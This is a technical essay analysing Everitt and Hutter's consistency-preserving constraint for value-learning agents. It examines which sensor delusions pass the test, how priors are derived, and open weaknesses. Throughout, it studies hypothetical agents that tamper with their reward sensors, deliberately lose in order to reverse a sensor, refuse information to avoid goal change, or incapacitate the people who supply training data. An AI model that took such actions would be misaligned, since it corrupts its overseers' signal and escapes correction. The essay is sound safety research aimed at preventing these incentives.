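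Suppose the person in Everitt and Hutter's fridge example thinks there is a 70% chance of milk. Looking inside will raise that belief to 1 or lower it to 0, but the average belief after looking is still 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Holding up the photograph of milk and taking it as proof would raise the average to 1, which the constraint forbids.

Losing honestly at chess, like looking honestly in the fridge, is as informative as an action can be, because the reward the agent receives will show which candidate is true. Moving to the neutral board also passes the test, but the agent learns nothing from it because both candidates predict a reward of 0.

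### What the theorem covers

The theorem concerns an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It shows that if the agent chooses among consistency-preserving (CP) actions, it can't raise an action's value by steering the evidence toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy.

This rules out only indirect wireheading. A candidate that rewards delusion directly could still make a deluded state attractive, so Everitt and Hutter also state the result for a class in which every candidate is inner-state-based. The value of a permitted action then doesn't depend on what the action does to the sensors.

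The agent gains nothing from deluding itself in this case, but it may still do so. The neutral board is worth 0 whether the sensor works or is fixed at 0, and both plans pass the test, so the formula gives the agent no reason to prefer either. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that the agent may delude itself inadvertently and that someone else may tamper with its sensors.

The model also assumes a principal who judges the actual state and never errs, so the theorem offers no general protection for the principal. In their slides, Everitt and Hutter ask whether the agent would drug people to make them happy forever. They answer that it depends on whether the action is CP, and hence on whether the agent is already fairly certain that such states have high utility. The CP test would rule out the plan if the agent thought these states had only an even chance of being good but predicted that drugged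 people would certainly reward it, and would allow the plan if the agent was already convinced that the states were good.

### From no incentive to correct learning

Everitt and Hutter use the theorem to justify replacing the true reward ř with the observed reward r in the posterior. The theorem isn't enough by itself, so they also assume that self-delusion happens only when the agent deliberately chooses it (the *deliberate-delusion assumption*).

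Their argument runs in this order:

1. The designers build the agent to update on observed rewards and allow it only CP actions.
2. By the theorem, the agent has no incentive to delude itself. The proof of this never uses r = ř.
3. An agent without an incentive will not deliberately tamper, so by the assumption its sensors keep working.
4. The observed reward is therefore the true reward, and C(u | s, r) is the posterior that Bayes' rule prescribes for the true reward.

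The theorem doesn't need accurate rewards, which would have made the argument circular. The argument is weaker where it moves from having no incentive to tamper to not tampering, since an indifferent agent might do either. Everitt and Hutter reply that self-delusion usually takes deliberate effort, which the agent could have spent on its task. If rewiring a sensor lowered the agent's expected utility by even a thousandth of a point, the agent would leave the sensor alone. This is plausible for a robot that would have to stop work and find a screwdriver. In the small chess example, the agent can choose any delusion function without extra effort, so only the assumption itself breaks the tie between tampering and not tampering.

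Ordinary faults are harder to dismiss. A loose wire might make the sensor read 1 on a lost board, and that one reading would permanently rule out u₁, the true function. The constraint wouldn't prevent this because it checks what the agent forecasts before acting, and the agent wouldn't have foreseen the fault.

### Why not optimise the short formula directly?

If the constrained agent ends up maximising Σ_{s,u} B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s), its designers could apparently program that formula in from the start and drop the constraint. Everitt and Hutter agree that this would avoid wireheading, but they object that such an agent would do badly if it had to act more than once.

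If C(u) stayed the same at every step, the agent would never learn anything about the true utility function. Its designers could instead replace C(u) at each step t with C_t(u), the agent's beliefs given all the rewards so far. The agent would then be maximising a different function at each step,

u_t(s) = Σ_u C_t(u) · u(s),

and at step t it would judge the whole future by u_t. It could foresee that its later self would pursue some other function and make what now look like bad choices, so it would have a reason to prevent the change.

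Armstrong's original version of the cake-or-death problem is an example of this. His agent also assigns probability 0.5 to each of the two utility functions, but it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death counts for 1 under the relevant function. It can first ask which function is correct without losing any utility, and the answer will remove its uncertainty. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it is equally likely to end up baking one cake or causing three deaths. Those outcomes are worth 0.5 and 1.5 under its current beliefs, so asking is worth (0.5 + 1.5) / 2 = 1, and the agent prefers not to ask.

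Unlike the sandwich drone, which didn't ask because asking carried a penalty, Armstrong's agent refuses information even when there is no penalty, because the information would change what it does. If it valued each outcome using the beliefs it would hold after hearing the answer, asking would be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

A companion paper examines the same conflict in agents that can rewrite themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, compared three ways for an agent to evaluate its future:

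| How the agent evaluates the future | What it does when it can rewrite itself |
|---|---|
| By the utility function it will have at the time | Rewrites the function to give every outcome the maximum value |
| By its current function, ignoring how a rewrite would change its later behaviour | Is indifferent to rewriting, so it may damage itself by accident |
| By its current function, taking those changes into account | Makes only changes that are harmless by that function |

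The last of these designs is the safe one if the initial utility function is right. But Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent learns by changing that function, it will have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. In 2018, Everitt and Hutter added that it could stop the learning by incapacitating the people who supply the training data. They also described a milder problem, in which the agent's plans keep changing with its goals, like someone who books dental appointments and always cancels them at the last moment.

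The constrained VRL agent evaluates an outcome by C(u | s, r), the beliefs it will have after observing the reward. Its plan already accounts for the change in its beliefs, so it has no reason to prevent that change. Evaluating outcomes this way also gave the unconstrained agent a reason to tamper, since it could choose which beliefs it would have. The constraint removes that choice but leaves the agent willing to learn. This reply to the objection is persuasive but informal, because the 2016 theorem covers a single step and the two designs differ only over several.

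### What designers have to supply

Much of the constraint's appeal to designers is that the agent only has to report the two sets of probabilities it assigns to rewards, and a program can check whether they match. Designers don't need to list forbidden actions, which would require predicting how every sequence of limb movements might alter a sensor. They also don't need to read the agent's internal state to find out whether it believes its sensors are working.

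Everitt and Hutter compare the main designs as follows.

| Design | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | What designers must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Yes | No | Nothing further |
| Utility maximiser | No | Yes | A utility function over states |
| Value learner in general | Depends | Depends | How observations bear on utility |
| Constrained VRL agent | Yes | Yes | A prior over utility functions |

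The "yes" for wireheading in the last row is meant in the theorem's one-step sense. The constrained agent also needs the forecasts B(s | a) and B(r | s), as does any reinforcement learning agent that plans with a model.

The agent needs a separate test because it keeps those forecasts apart from its beliefs about utility. Everitt and Hutter observed in 2018 that an agent with one integrated set of Bayesian beliefs meets the equality automatically, by the law of total expectation, so a test would exclude no actions. They saw practical reasons for separate components, since engineers find them convenient and full Bayesian reasoning often takes too much computation. But they weren't sure that an agent with a test would be easier to build than an integrated one. Its designers still have to find a prior C(u) that agrees with the forecasts B(r | s) in every undeluded state, and Everitt and Hutter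 had no robust general method for finding one.

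## Making the two reward distributions agree

The consistency test depends on the agent's reward forecasts, B(r | s), matching the probabilities implied by its beliefs about utility, C(r | s), whenever the sensors work. Everitt and Hutter sketch two ways to achieve this. Designers can start with the forecasts and derive a prior over utility functions from them, or start with the prior and build the forecasts from it. The first is more convenient because any agent that plans with a model of its environment already has forecasts.

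### Deriving the prior from the forecasts

Designers first need some *trusted states*, in which they are sure the agent's sensors work. They can run or simulate the agent in situations where they know it isn't deluding itself, and use the states it reaches. They don't have to recognise every trusted state, which may be impossible if they can't read the agent's internal representation.

In a trusted state s, the consistency assumption supplies one equation for each possible reward r_i:

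B(r_i | s) = Σ_j C(r_i | s, u_j) · C(u_j).

The designers can get the left-hand side by querying the agent. C(r_i | s, u_j) is 1 if the candidate u_j assigns the state the value r_i, and 0 otherwise. Only the prior probabilities C(u_j) are unknown. The equations can be written together as

b = M c,

where b lists the forecasts, c lists the unknown prior probabilities, and M is a table of zeros and ones with a row for each reward and a column for each candidate. Each further trusted state adds more rows to b and M. If M is square and has an inverse, the solution is c = M⁻¹b. Otherwise the designers can use least squares, which picks the c that makes the squared differences between b and Mc add up to as little as possible:

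c = (MᵀM)⁻¹ Mᵀ b,

where Mᵀ is M with its rows and columns swapped. This formula needs MᵀM to have an inverse, which it lacks if some column of M is a combination of the others.

If the trusted state in the chess example is the lost board with a working sensor, the agent forecasts a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. Only u₁ assigns −1 to this board and only u₂ assigns 1, so the equations are C(u₁) = 2/3 and C(u₂) = 1/3. The designers therefore recover the whole prior.

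The neutral board doesn't help determine the prior. Both candidates assign it 0, so the only equation left is C(u₁) + C(u₂) = 1, which is true of any prior. Software may still return an answer. When several solutions fit equally well, the least-squares routine in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, returns the one whose entries have the smallest sum of squares, which is 1/2 and 1/2 here. An agent with that prior would reject an honest loss, because its forecast of 2/3 and 1/3 no longer matches.

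Each trusted state supplies one equation for each of the |R| possible rewards, so Everitt and Hutter give |U| / |R| as a lower bound on the number of trusted states needed, where |U| is the number of candidates. The real requirement can be slightly higher because the forecasts for every state add up to 1, which makes the equations overlap. With 14 candidates and 7 rewards, the bound is 2, but two states supply at most 13 independent equations. Both counts assume well-chosen states, since an agent could recover nothing from even a hundred neutral chessboards.

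The true utility function and u^RL, the function that equals the reward reading, have identical columns in M, so no trusted state can distinguish them. The equations fix only their combined weight, which NumPy's rule would divide equally between them. An equal share is far from the very low prior that was supposed to make u^RL harmless.

A mistake about which states to trust can also defeat the constraint. Suppose the designers trust a lost board without noticing that its sensor is stuck at 1. The agent forecasts a 1 with certainty, so the equations give u₂ a probability of 1. B and C now both give a reward of 1 with certainty for the plan to lose and jam the sensor, so that plan passes the test and the agent values it at 1. A plan to lose without jamming the sensor fails the test.

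Designers may find it easier to trust an action than a state. Doing nothing, for example, probably leaves the sensors alone. If the designers can identify the states it might lead to, they can use those in the equations.

This construction does solve the problem of a forecaster that has information missing from the prior. If the agent has learned from thousands of finished games to expect −1 on every lost board, the equations give u₁ a probability of 1, so the agent's beliefs about utility come to match its forecasts.

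### Building the forecasts from the prior

The second construction starts with C(u) and adds a *sensor model*, B(r | s, ř), which gives the probability of observing reward r in state s when the true reward is ř. The forecast is then

B(r | s) = Σ_{u,ř} C(u) · C(ř | s, u) · B(r | s, ř).

The agent forecasts the sensor's reading by working out how likely each true reward is and how the sensor would change it. On the lost chessboard, a sensor jammed at 1 reports 1 for every true reward, so the forecast no longer matches C(r | s).

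Everitt and Hutter prove that the consistency assumption holds exactly when the sensor model is right about every state with working sensors. In such a state, the model gives r = ř with certainty, and the formula reduces to C(r | s). But the test works only if the model is also right about tampering. If the model classified a jammed sensor as working, B and C would agree about the jammed state too, and the action would pass the test.

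Designers with a correct sensor model would hardly need the constraint, because it was meant for cases where nobody can write such a model. Everitt and Hutter therefore consider the first construction more feasible, although the second satisfies the assumption more cleanly.

The paper also mentions a third possibility, using two very general priors, one over all computable environments and the other over all computable utility functions, each favouring simpler hypotheses. The two might be consistent enough for the theorem to hold approximately, but nobody has proved this.

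### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter tested the first construction on a simulated problem with 20 states, each combining one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions. The sensor worked in the first condition, reversed the sign of the reward in the second, always read −3 in the third, and always read 3 in the fourth. Rewards could be any whole number from −3 to 3, and the agent could move to any state.

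The ten candidate utility functions had the form

u(x) = c₀ + c₁ · x + c₂ · sin(x + c₂),

rounded to the nearest allowed reward, where x numbered the states from −10 to 9. They included two constant functions, two straight lines, two waves and four combinations of a line and a wave. The prior favoured simple functions, with weights in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, so the function that assigned 0 to every state began with a probability of about 0.34.

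The constrained agent received the forecasts B(r | s) and two trusted states. It used these to recover the prior to within rounding error (about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶). It then discarded every state in which B and C differed by more than 0.01 for any reward.

| Agent | Sensor in the chosen state | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | Always reads 3 | 3 |
| Constrained agent | Works | About 0.96 |

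The reward maximiser chose a state in which the forecast probability of a reward of 3 was 1, while the prior implied a probability of only about 0.33. The constrained agent therefore could not choose that state. Under most settings, the permitted states all had working sensors, though one logged run also permitted a state that reversed the reward.

The constrained agent could also learn. In one run, where the true reward function was a wave, the agent moved to its preferred state and observed a reward of 1, which ruled out every other candidate. It then moved to a state worth 2 under the true function and stayed there. The agent did not plan ahead, so the run shows only that it could learn between separate one-step choices. The reward maximiser observed a reward of 3 at every step, whichever function was true.

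The experiment is weak evidence that the method would work for a real agent. Everitt and Hutter built the forecasts from the prior and a sensor model that described all four conditions correctly, and the agent then recovered that prior. This confirms the algebra and the code, but it doesn't show that anyone could extract a prior from a forecaster trained on experience.

The utility functions also depended on the state number, which changed with the sensor condition. Breaking a sensor could therefore change a state's utility even if the rest of the world stayed the same. In the chess example, by contrast, the candidate utility functions depend only on the board. The experiment didn't test the hard case for the constraint, in which an agent has candidates like those in the chess example and must learn for itself what tampering does to its sensors.

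### How close the match has to be

The theorem requires B and C to be exactly equal, but the experiment allowed them to differ by 0.01 for each reward. Everitt and Hutter leave open how much such approximations matter, though for a single step the effect can be found with a short calculation.

As long as C gives a nonzero probability to every reward that B predicts, the VRL value V(a) equals the expected observed reward. It then differs from the expected utility under the agent's present beliefs by

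Σ_s B(s | a) · Σ_r [B(r | s) − C(r | s)] · r.

The inner sum is the average reward under B minus the average reward under C. In the toy experiment, this difference is largest when B exceeds C by 0.01 for each of the rewards 1, 2 and 3 and is 0.01 below C for each of −1, −2 and −3. The error is then 0.01 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 2 + 3) = 0.12. The agent might prefer a slightly deluded state to an honest one whose expected utility is up to 0.12 higher, on a scale from −3 to 3.

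Limiting the difference in each probability works badly when there are many possible rewards. Suppose the rewards are the whole numbers from −100 to 100 and C considers all 201 equally likely, with a probability of about 0.005 each. B could give the 67 highest rewards a probability of about 0.015 each and all the others zero. No probability would differ by more than 0.01, but the average reward would rise from 0 to 67. Designers would do better to limit the difference between the averages.

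If the averages under B and C are equal, the error is zero even when the distributions differ. Errors can also cancel across the states an action might lead to, so for one step the equality could hold on average over those states. This is another of Everitt and Hutter's open questions.

Even when the averages are equal, the agent can learn something false. Suppose three candidates assign the lost board −1, 0 and 1, with prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If the agent jams its sensor at 0, the average reward is 0 under both B and C, so the agent gains nothing from jamming. But it becomes certain of the second candidate, to which it had given a probability of only 0.2. This action would fail the full test. An agent that has to act again needs the full test, because it would use the false belief in its next choice.

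### Honest actions that fail the test

The test can also exclude an action that leaves the sensors working perfectly. This happens when the agent's forecasting part uses information about the evaluator that its beliefs about utility don't yet include.

Suppose a household robot is about to ask its owner whether to bake a chocolate or a lemon cake. Under its beliefs about utility, the owner is equally likely to want either cake, and it treats the answer as truthful, so C gives the answer "chocolate" a probability of 0.5. The forecasting part predicts "chocolate" with probability 0.95 because cocoa is on the owner's shopping list. The constraint forbids the robot from asking this honest and useful question because the two probabilities differ.

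The robot would get the same two numbers if it planned to ask a leading question, worded so that the owner would probably say "chocolate" whatever they wanted. With the shopping list, the robot should raise its belief in chocolate to 0.95 before it asks, and the question would then pass the test, but with the leading question it should keep its belief at 0.5. The robot can use the test to detect the mismatch, but not to tell which correction to make.

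Mistakes by the evaluator cause similar false alarms. Suppose the chess agent is certain of u₁, but its judge announces the wrong result in one game out of ten. A good forecaster will predict a reward of 1 on a lost board with probability 0.1, while C gives that reward a probability of zero. The designers can fix this by replacing the zeros and ones in C(r | s, u) with the judge's error rates. The proof still works, but the designers need an accurate model of the judge.

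### When the true utility function is missing

Both constructions assume that the list of candidates contains the true utility function, or at least that some prior over the list fits the forecasts. If an important candidate is missing, least squares returns the best available fit, which may not be a set of probabilities.

For example, suppose the agent is certain that state A has a reward of 1 and state B has a reward of −1. Its three candidates are as follows.

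| Candidate | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | −1 | −1 |
| u₂ | −1 | 1 |
| u₃ | 1 | 1 |

None of the candidates assigns 1 to A and −1 to B, but least squares still fits the forecasts exactly by giving the candidates weights of 1, −1 and 1. The weights add up to 1, so the negative weight is the only sign of the error. A solver that allowed only valid probabilities would leave a visible gap between the forecasts and the fit.

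More data doesn't necessarily help. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) considers a system that learns a reward function from a fixed set of data and then chooses a policy. For every learning method, the paper finds a possible true reward function that leaves the policy short of the best one by an amount of order

√(κε) + R_max · √(κ log|F| / N),

with a probability that stays above some fixed level. N is the number of observations, |F| the number of candidate functions, R_max the largest reward, and κ measures how poorly the data cover the choices the system might make. The second term shrinks as N grows. The first depends on ε, the distance between the true function and the candidates, and no amount of data removes it. In the paper's hard cases, the error sits on choices that make up only 1/(2κ) of the data. That is a worrying place for it to be in this setting too, since trusted states are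 likely to be ordinary ones and the agent needs its beliefs most when it considers unusual actions.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) points out that an agent can track its uncertainty over candidate reward functions and still overlook the possibility that none of them is correct. In the paper's example, a woman pushes a robot arm away because she wants it to keep its distance. None of the robot's candidates involves distance from people, so it takes the push as evidence for some other goal. The paper proposes that the robot learn less from a correction that looks irrelevant to every candidate.

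*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) developed this into an estimate of how well the robot can explain what a person does, and tested it with people and a robot arm. The estimate helped the robot detect input it couldn't explain. But a large class of candidates may always contain one that fits tolerably well, and the method couldn't distinguish a missing goal from a wrong model of how people behave. A mismatch between B and C could also come from either of these problems, or from tampering.

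*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a theoretical result by Skalse and Abate on learning from behaviour. A learner that assumes people always act optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption. It is robust to quite a range of errors if it instead uses the *Boltzmann model*, which assumes that people choose better actions more often than worse ones.

A subtler mistake is to misunderstand what people are evaluating. A chess judge might give a strong position a reward of 1 because it usually leads to a win, while C assumes that the judge values the position for its own sake. An agent could then pursue strong positions and never finish a game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, in a simple example, even slightly confusing means with ends can cause severe misalignment.

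### What reward data can identify

Even with the right candidates and accurate data, several utility functions may fit equally well, as u₁ and u₂ do on the neutral board. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains with several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations and comparisons between courses of action. Some remains even with infinite data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a source of data as a function f that takes a reward function and returns what the learner sees. The learner can't distinguish two reward functions if f returns the same thing for both.

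When the data are an expert's behaviour, one source of ambiguity is *potential shaping*. Give every state s an arbitrary number Φ(s), and change the reward for taking action a in state s to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β · E[Φ(s′)],

where s′ is the next state, E[Φ(s′)] is the expected value of Φ there, and β is the discount the agent applies to each further step. The additions cancel from one step to the next, leaving only Φ of the starting state, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the theorem that behaviour can identify a reward function only up to such changes, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to more general sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour reveals nothing about rewards in situations the expert never enters.

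An agent that receives a numerical reward for each state it visits avoids the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, because it observes the reward directly. It still learns nothing certain about the rewards of unvisited states unless its candidate reward functions relate them to the rewards of visited ones. An agent that learns from behaviour has both problems.

Potential shaping is harmless as long as the environment works the same way. If actions start to have different effects, E[Φ(s′)] changes, the additions no longer cancel, and two reward functions that recommended the same behaviour may disagree. Observing people in several environments can therefore help distinguish between reward functions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that even unlimited feedback in one environment leaves some ambiguity, and gives a method for choosing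 environments and questions that reduce it. Comparisons narrowed the possibilities most when data were unlimited, but demonstrations narrowed them more per query when there were few queries.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the expert giving the demonstrations may be slightly mistaken about the goal, and the learned reward function still transfers to other environments about as well as the expert does. But the analysis depends on the expert sometimes choosing worse actions, because an expert who always picks the best action doesn't reveal how much worse the others are.

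An agent can also ask about the gaps in its data. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The person might not care about the laptop, or might just have been concentrating on the cup. To find out, the robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and requests new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, this recovered the intended reward function better than random questions or more unguided demonstrations. Similarly, the chess agent's designers could ask for its forecast on a lost board instead of collecting more neutral ones.

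If no further data are available, the designers can keep every solution that fits. Research on games has met the same problem with linear equations much like b = Mc. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) notes that the exact reward function can't be recovered from a fixed pair of policies if the equations have no inverse, and instead recovers one that approximately preserves the players' behaviour. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) uses least squares to find the whole set of reward functions that fit. If the chess agent had only the neutral board to learn from, this second method would give every prior from complete certainty in u₁ to complete certainty in u₂, so an honest loss could be worth anything from −1 to 1.

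## Self-deluding actions that satisfy the constraint

The consistency test compares two probability distributions over rewards and does not involve checking the sensor. A self-deluding action therefore passes if the altered sensor would give each reading with the same probability as a working one. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that such actions exist, and their definitions make it possible to identify them.

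### Which delusions pass

Suppose the agent's forecasts are right about its sensors, including altered ones. It then forecasts a reading by passing its beliefs about the true reward through the delusion function d:

B(r | s) = Σ_{ř: d(ř) = r} C(ř | s).

The probability of reading r is the combined probability of all the true rewards that the sensor would turn into r. An action that leads to state s satisfies the constraint if this probability equals C(r | s) for every reward r.

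Call a reward *possible* in state s if C(r | s) is greater than zero. If there are finitely many rewards, the definitions limit d as follows:

1. The function d must turn every possible reward into a possible reward. Otherwise the agent would forecast a reading that its beliefs rule out.
2. Every possible reward must also be the reading for at least one possible true reward, or the agent would forecast it with probability zero. Since d gives only one reading for each true reward, there are just enough readings to go round, and no two possible rewards can share one. So d only rearranges the possible rewards.
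3. Each possible reading then comes from a single possible true reward ř, so B(d(ř) | s) = C(ř | s). The test requires B(d(ř) | s) = C(d(ř) | s). The agent must therefore consider ř and d(ř) equally probable.

Any d that meets these conditions satisfies the constraint, whatever it does to the impossible rewards, because they add nothing to the sum. So the delusions that satisfy the constraint are those that permute rewards of equal believed probability. The same holds for an infinite list of rewards. Only finitely many rewards can share any given positive probability, so the argument can start with the most probable rewards and work down.

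The small chess example has three rewards, so there are 3³ = 27 possible delusion functions, including the identity. How many of them satisfy the constraint depends on what the agent believes about the board.

| Believed probabilities of −1, 0 and 1 | Functions that pass | A delusion that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (neutral board) | 9 | Sensor fixed at 0 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 (lost board) | 3 | 0 reported as 1, other rewards unchanged |
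| 1/2, 0, 1/2 (lost board, even odds) | 6 | −1 and 1 swapped |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (no idea) | 6 | Any reshuffling of the three rewards |

A sensor stuck at a single value passes only if the agent is already certain of that value.

The freedom to alter impossible rewards can do harm if the agent's list of candidate utility functions is incomplete. Suppose the judge is scoring a practice game and gives a lost board 0, which neither candidate allows. A working sensor would report the 0, showing that the list is missing something. The delusion that turns 0 into 1 would instead make the agent certain of u₂, the candidate under which losing is good.

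### A mistake in the chess example

Everitt and Hutter say that two delusions satisfy the constraint in their chess example: fixing the sensor at 0, and swapping −1 and 1 while leaving 0 unchanged. They say any action that includes either delusion also satisfies it, because both delusions preserve the relative likelihood of evidence for u₁ and u₂. This is correct for the neutral board but false for the lost board under their own definition. As before, each cell lists the probabilities of −1, 0 and 1.

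| Resulting state | Forecast B(r \| s) | Implied by beliefs, C(r \| s) | CP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral board, sensor fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral board, −1 and 1 swapped | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Lost board, sensor fixed at 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |
| Lost board, −1 and 1 swapped | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | No |

On the lost board, the agent thinks the true reward is probably −1, so it forecasts that a swapped sensor will probably read 1. The swap doesn't preserve the balance of evidence, because it raises the agent's chance of becoming certain of u₂ from one in three with a working sensor to two in three. Fixing the sensor at 0 also fails, but because neither candidate allows a reward of 0 on that board. It wouldn't satisfy the constraint under any prior over the two candidates.

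The example then uses the no-wireheading theorem to value a loss at −1/3, whichever of these delusions accompanies it. But the theorem covers only actions that pass the test. The VRL value of losing with a swapped sensor is the expected observed reward:

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3.

That is higher than the 0 the agent would get from the neutral board. If designers followed the example literally and permitted the swap, the agent would lose on purpose and reverse its sensor. Losing with the sensor fixed at 0 has no defined value, because the agent would observe a reward that its beliefs rule out.

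The mistake does not affect the theorem or the constraint. An agent that applied the definition would reject both plans for the lost board, and its best remaining choice would still be the neutral board. But the example shows how easily a person can misjudge which delusions are harmless, even in a game with two boards and three rewards.

### Learning the opposite of the truth

On the lost board, the swap satisfies the constraint if the agent gives u₁ and u₂ equal probability. Both distributions then assign 1/2 to −1 and 1/2 to 1. Losing with a swapped sensor has an expected value of 0, the same as losing without the swap or moving to the neutral board, so the agent has no reason to prefer or avoid it.

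Suppose the agent takes this option. The true function is u₁, so the judge gives the lost board −1 and the sensor reports 1. The agent interprets the 1 as the judge's verdict and becomes certain of u₂. If u₂ had been the true function, it would have become certain of u₁, so it ends up certain of the wrong candidate in every case.

The agent's average later belief in u₂ is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2, the same as its prior. Conservation of expected evidence limits how far the agent can expect its beliefs to move on average, but it doesn't require them to move toward the truth. A person who always mixed up a thermometer's "hot" and "cold" readings could satisfy it too, if they initially thought hot and cold weather were equally likely.

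Ties can come from the choice of prior as well as from chance. Designers who know nothing that favours one candidate over another may well give them equal probability. If the agent has no idea which boards are good, every reshuffling of the rewards passes. A prior that favours simple functions could also come close to a tie, because a function and its negative are usually about equally simple to write down. If the program allows each pair of probabilities to differ by up to 0.01, as in the toy experiment, the swap passes when the agent's belief in u₁ lies between 0.495 and 0.505.

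In the toy experiment, most states with a reward-reversing sensor failed the test. Everitt and Hutter attribute this to asymmetries in the prior, so the result depended on how they happened to weight the candidates.

### Sensors that report what the agent already expects

An agent that is certain of a state's true reward will accept any delusion that leaves that reward unchanged. The delusion can change the other rewards in any way, including turning them all into the expected one. The test therefore becomes less selective as the agent learns. On the lost board, 3 of the 27 functions pass while the agent is uncertain, and 9 pass once it has learned that u₁ is true.

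An example occurs in the toy experiment's run where the true function was the wave 2.5 · sin(x + 2.5), with x being the state's number minus 10. Once the agent had identified the wave, the program permitted states 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 17. The sensor works in the first five of these but reverses the sign of the reward in state 17. For that state, x is 7, so the learned utility is 2.5 · sin(9.5) ≈ −0.19. This rounds to 0, so reversing the sign doesn't change the reported reward.

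The other four reversing states had learned utilities of −1, −1, 2 and −2, so their sensors would not have reported the number the agent expected. The states with sensors stuck at 3 or −3 also failed the constraint, because the rounded wave never reaches either value. The agent had no incentive to choose state 17, since state 16 was worth 2.

The same program would have permitted a sensor stuck at the maximum if the true reward function had been 0.5 · x, another of the ten candidates, and the agent had learned it. In state 18, the sensor always reads 3. There x is 8, so the function gives 4, which is capped at 3, the highest allowed reward. The agent would therefore expect the same reading that the stuck sensor gives, and the constraint would allow the state. State 16 has a working sensor and is also worth 3 under this function, so the agent's formula would give it no reason to prefer the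 working sensor.

If the agent's certainty is justified, it loses no information because it had nothing left to learn about that state. If the certainty is mistaken, the stuck sensor prevents the agent from correcting it. An agent that wrongly believes a lost board is worth 1 would discover its error as soon as a working sensor reported −1, but would never discover it with a sensor stuck at 1.

### Everitt and Hutter's defence

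Everitt and Hutter argue that an agent is unlikely to take the self-deluding actions that satisfy the constraint, because it has no incentive to and tampering takes effort. They also argue that modifying a signal can never make it more informative, and they expect the agent to prefer the more informative signal. In the conference version of the paper, they call inadvertent self-delusion "typically implausible".

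If the candidate utility functions do not depend on the sensors, the theorem rules out an agent tampering with its sensor for the sake of the reward when it makes a single choice. But the agent may have another reason to take an action that damages the sensor.

The argument from effort fails when avoiding the damage takes more effort than causing it. Suppose a cleaning robot is certain that finishing a room early is worth 1 and finishing it late is worth 0.99. The cable of its reward sensor lies across the shortest route, and driving over it would leave the sensor stuck at 1. Going round the cable would make the robot late. Both plans pass the test, so the robot drives over the cable to gain the extra 0.01, even though it has no incentive to delude itself.

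#### Why the argument from information does not help

The claim about informative signals rests on the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. If the agent learns about utility only through a signal, altering the signal can preserve or reduce the information it carries but cannot increase it. The inequality gives the agent no reason to avoid the delusions that satisfy the constraint, because each of them rearranges the possible rewards without merging any and so loses no information.

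When the odds on the lost board are even, for example, a working sensor carries one bit of information about which of the two candidates is true, and so does a swapped sensor. When the agent is certain of the reward, neither the working sensor nor the stuck one carries any information. A delusion that merged two possible rewards would lose information, but it would fail the test anyway.

The swapped sensor's one bit is useful only to someone who knows about the swap. The agent's forecasting part accounts for the swap, but the part that learns utility still interprets a reading of 1 as a true reward of 1. The agent therefore expects to become equally certain with either sensor, so even a strong preference for certainty would not make it choose the working one. In any case, the theorem's formula for an action's one-step value contains no term for what the agent learns.

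A sensor that gave random readings would be worse. The model excludes such sensors because its delusion functions always turn a given true reward into the same reading. Suppose a damaged sensor reported −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, regardless of the judge. On the lost board these probabilities match the agent's beliefs, so the action satisfies the constraint even though the reading carries no information. The agent would still treat the reading as conclusive, and if u₁ were true, it would become certain of u₂ one time in three. The inequality correctly implies that this sensor is less informative than a working one, but the agent would not notice the difference.

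#### Accidents and other people

An unforeseen fault, such as a loose wire that makes the sensor read 1 on a lost board, can do more harm than just giving the agent a false belief, because the agent's beliefs also determine what the test permits. Once the agent is certain of u₂, C assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1 on that board. If the forecasting part learns from the same reading, B does too, and the plan to lose and jam the sensor at 1, which the constraint originally excluded, now passes. The agent also values this plan at 1, so it has a reason to lose deliberately.

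In their 2018 report, Everitt and Hutter describe a similar loop in an agent that judges its plans by the reward data it has received so far. If the agent accidentally corrupts its reward signal and gets a higher reward, it learns that the accident was good and repeats the behaviour. They thought that only sufficiently rich data about other situations could correct this. They were more cautious about accidents here than in 2016, though they were discussing a different design.

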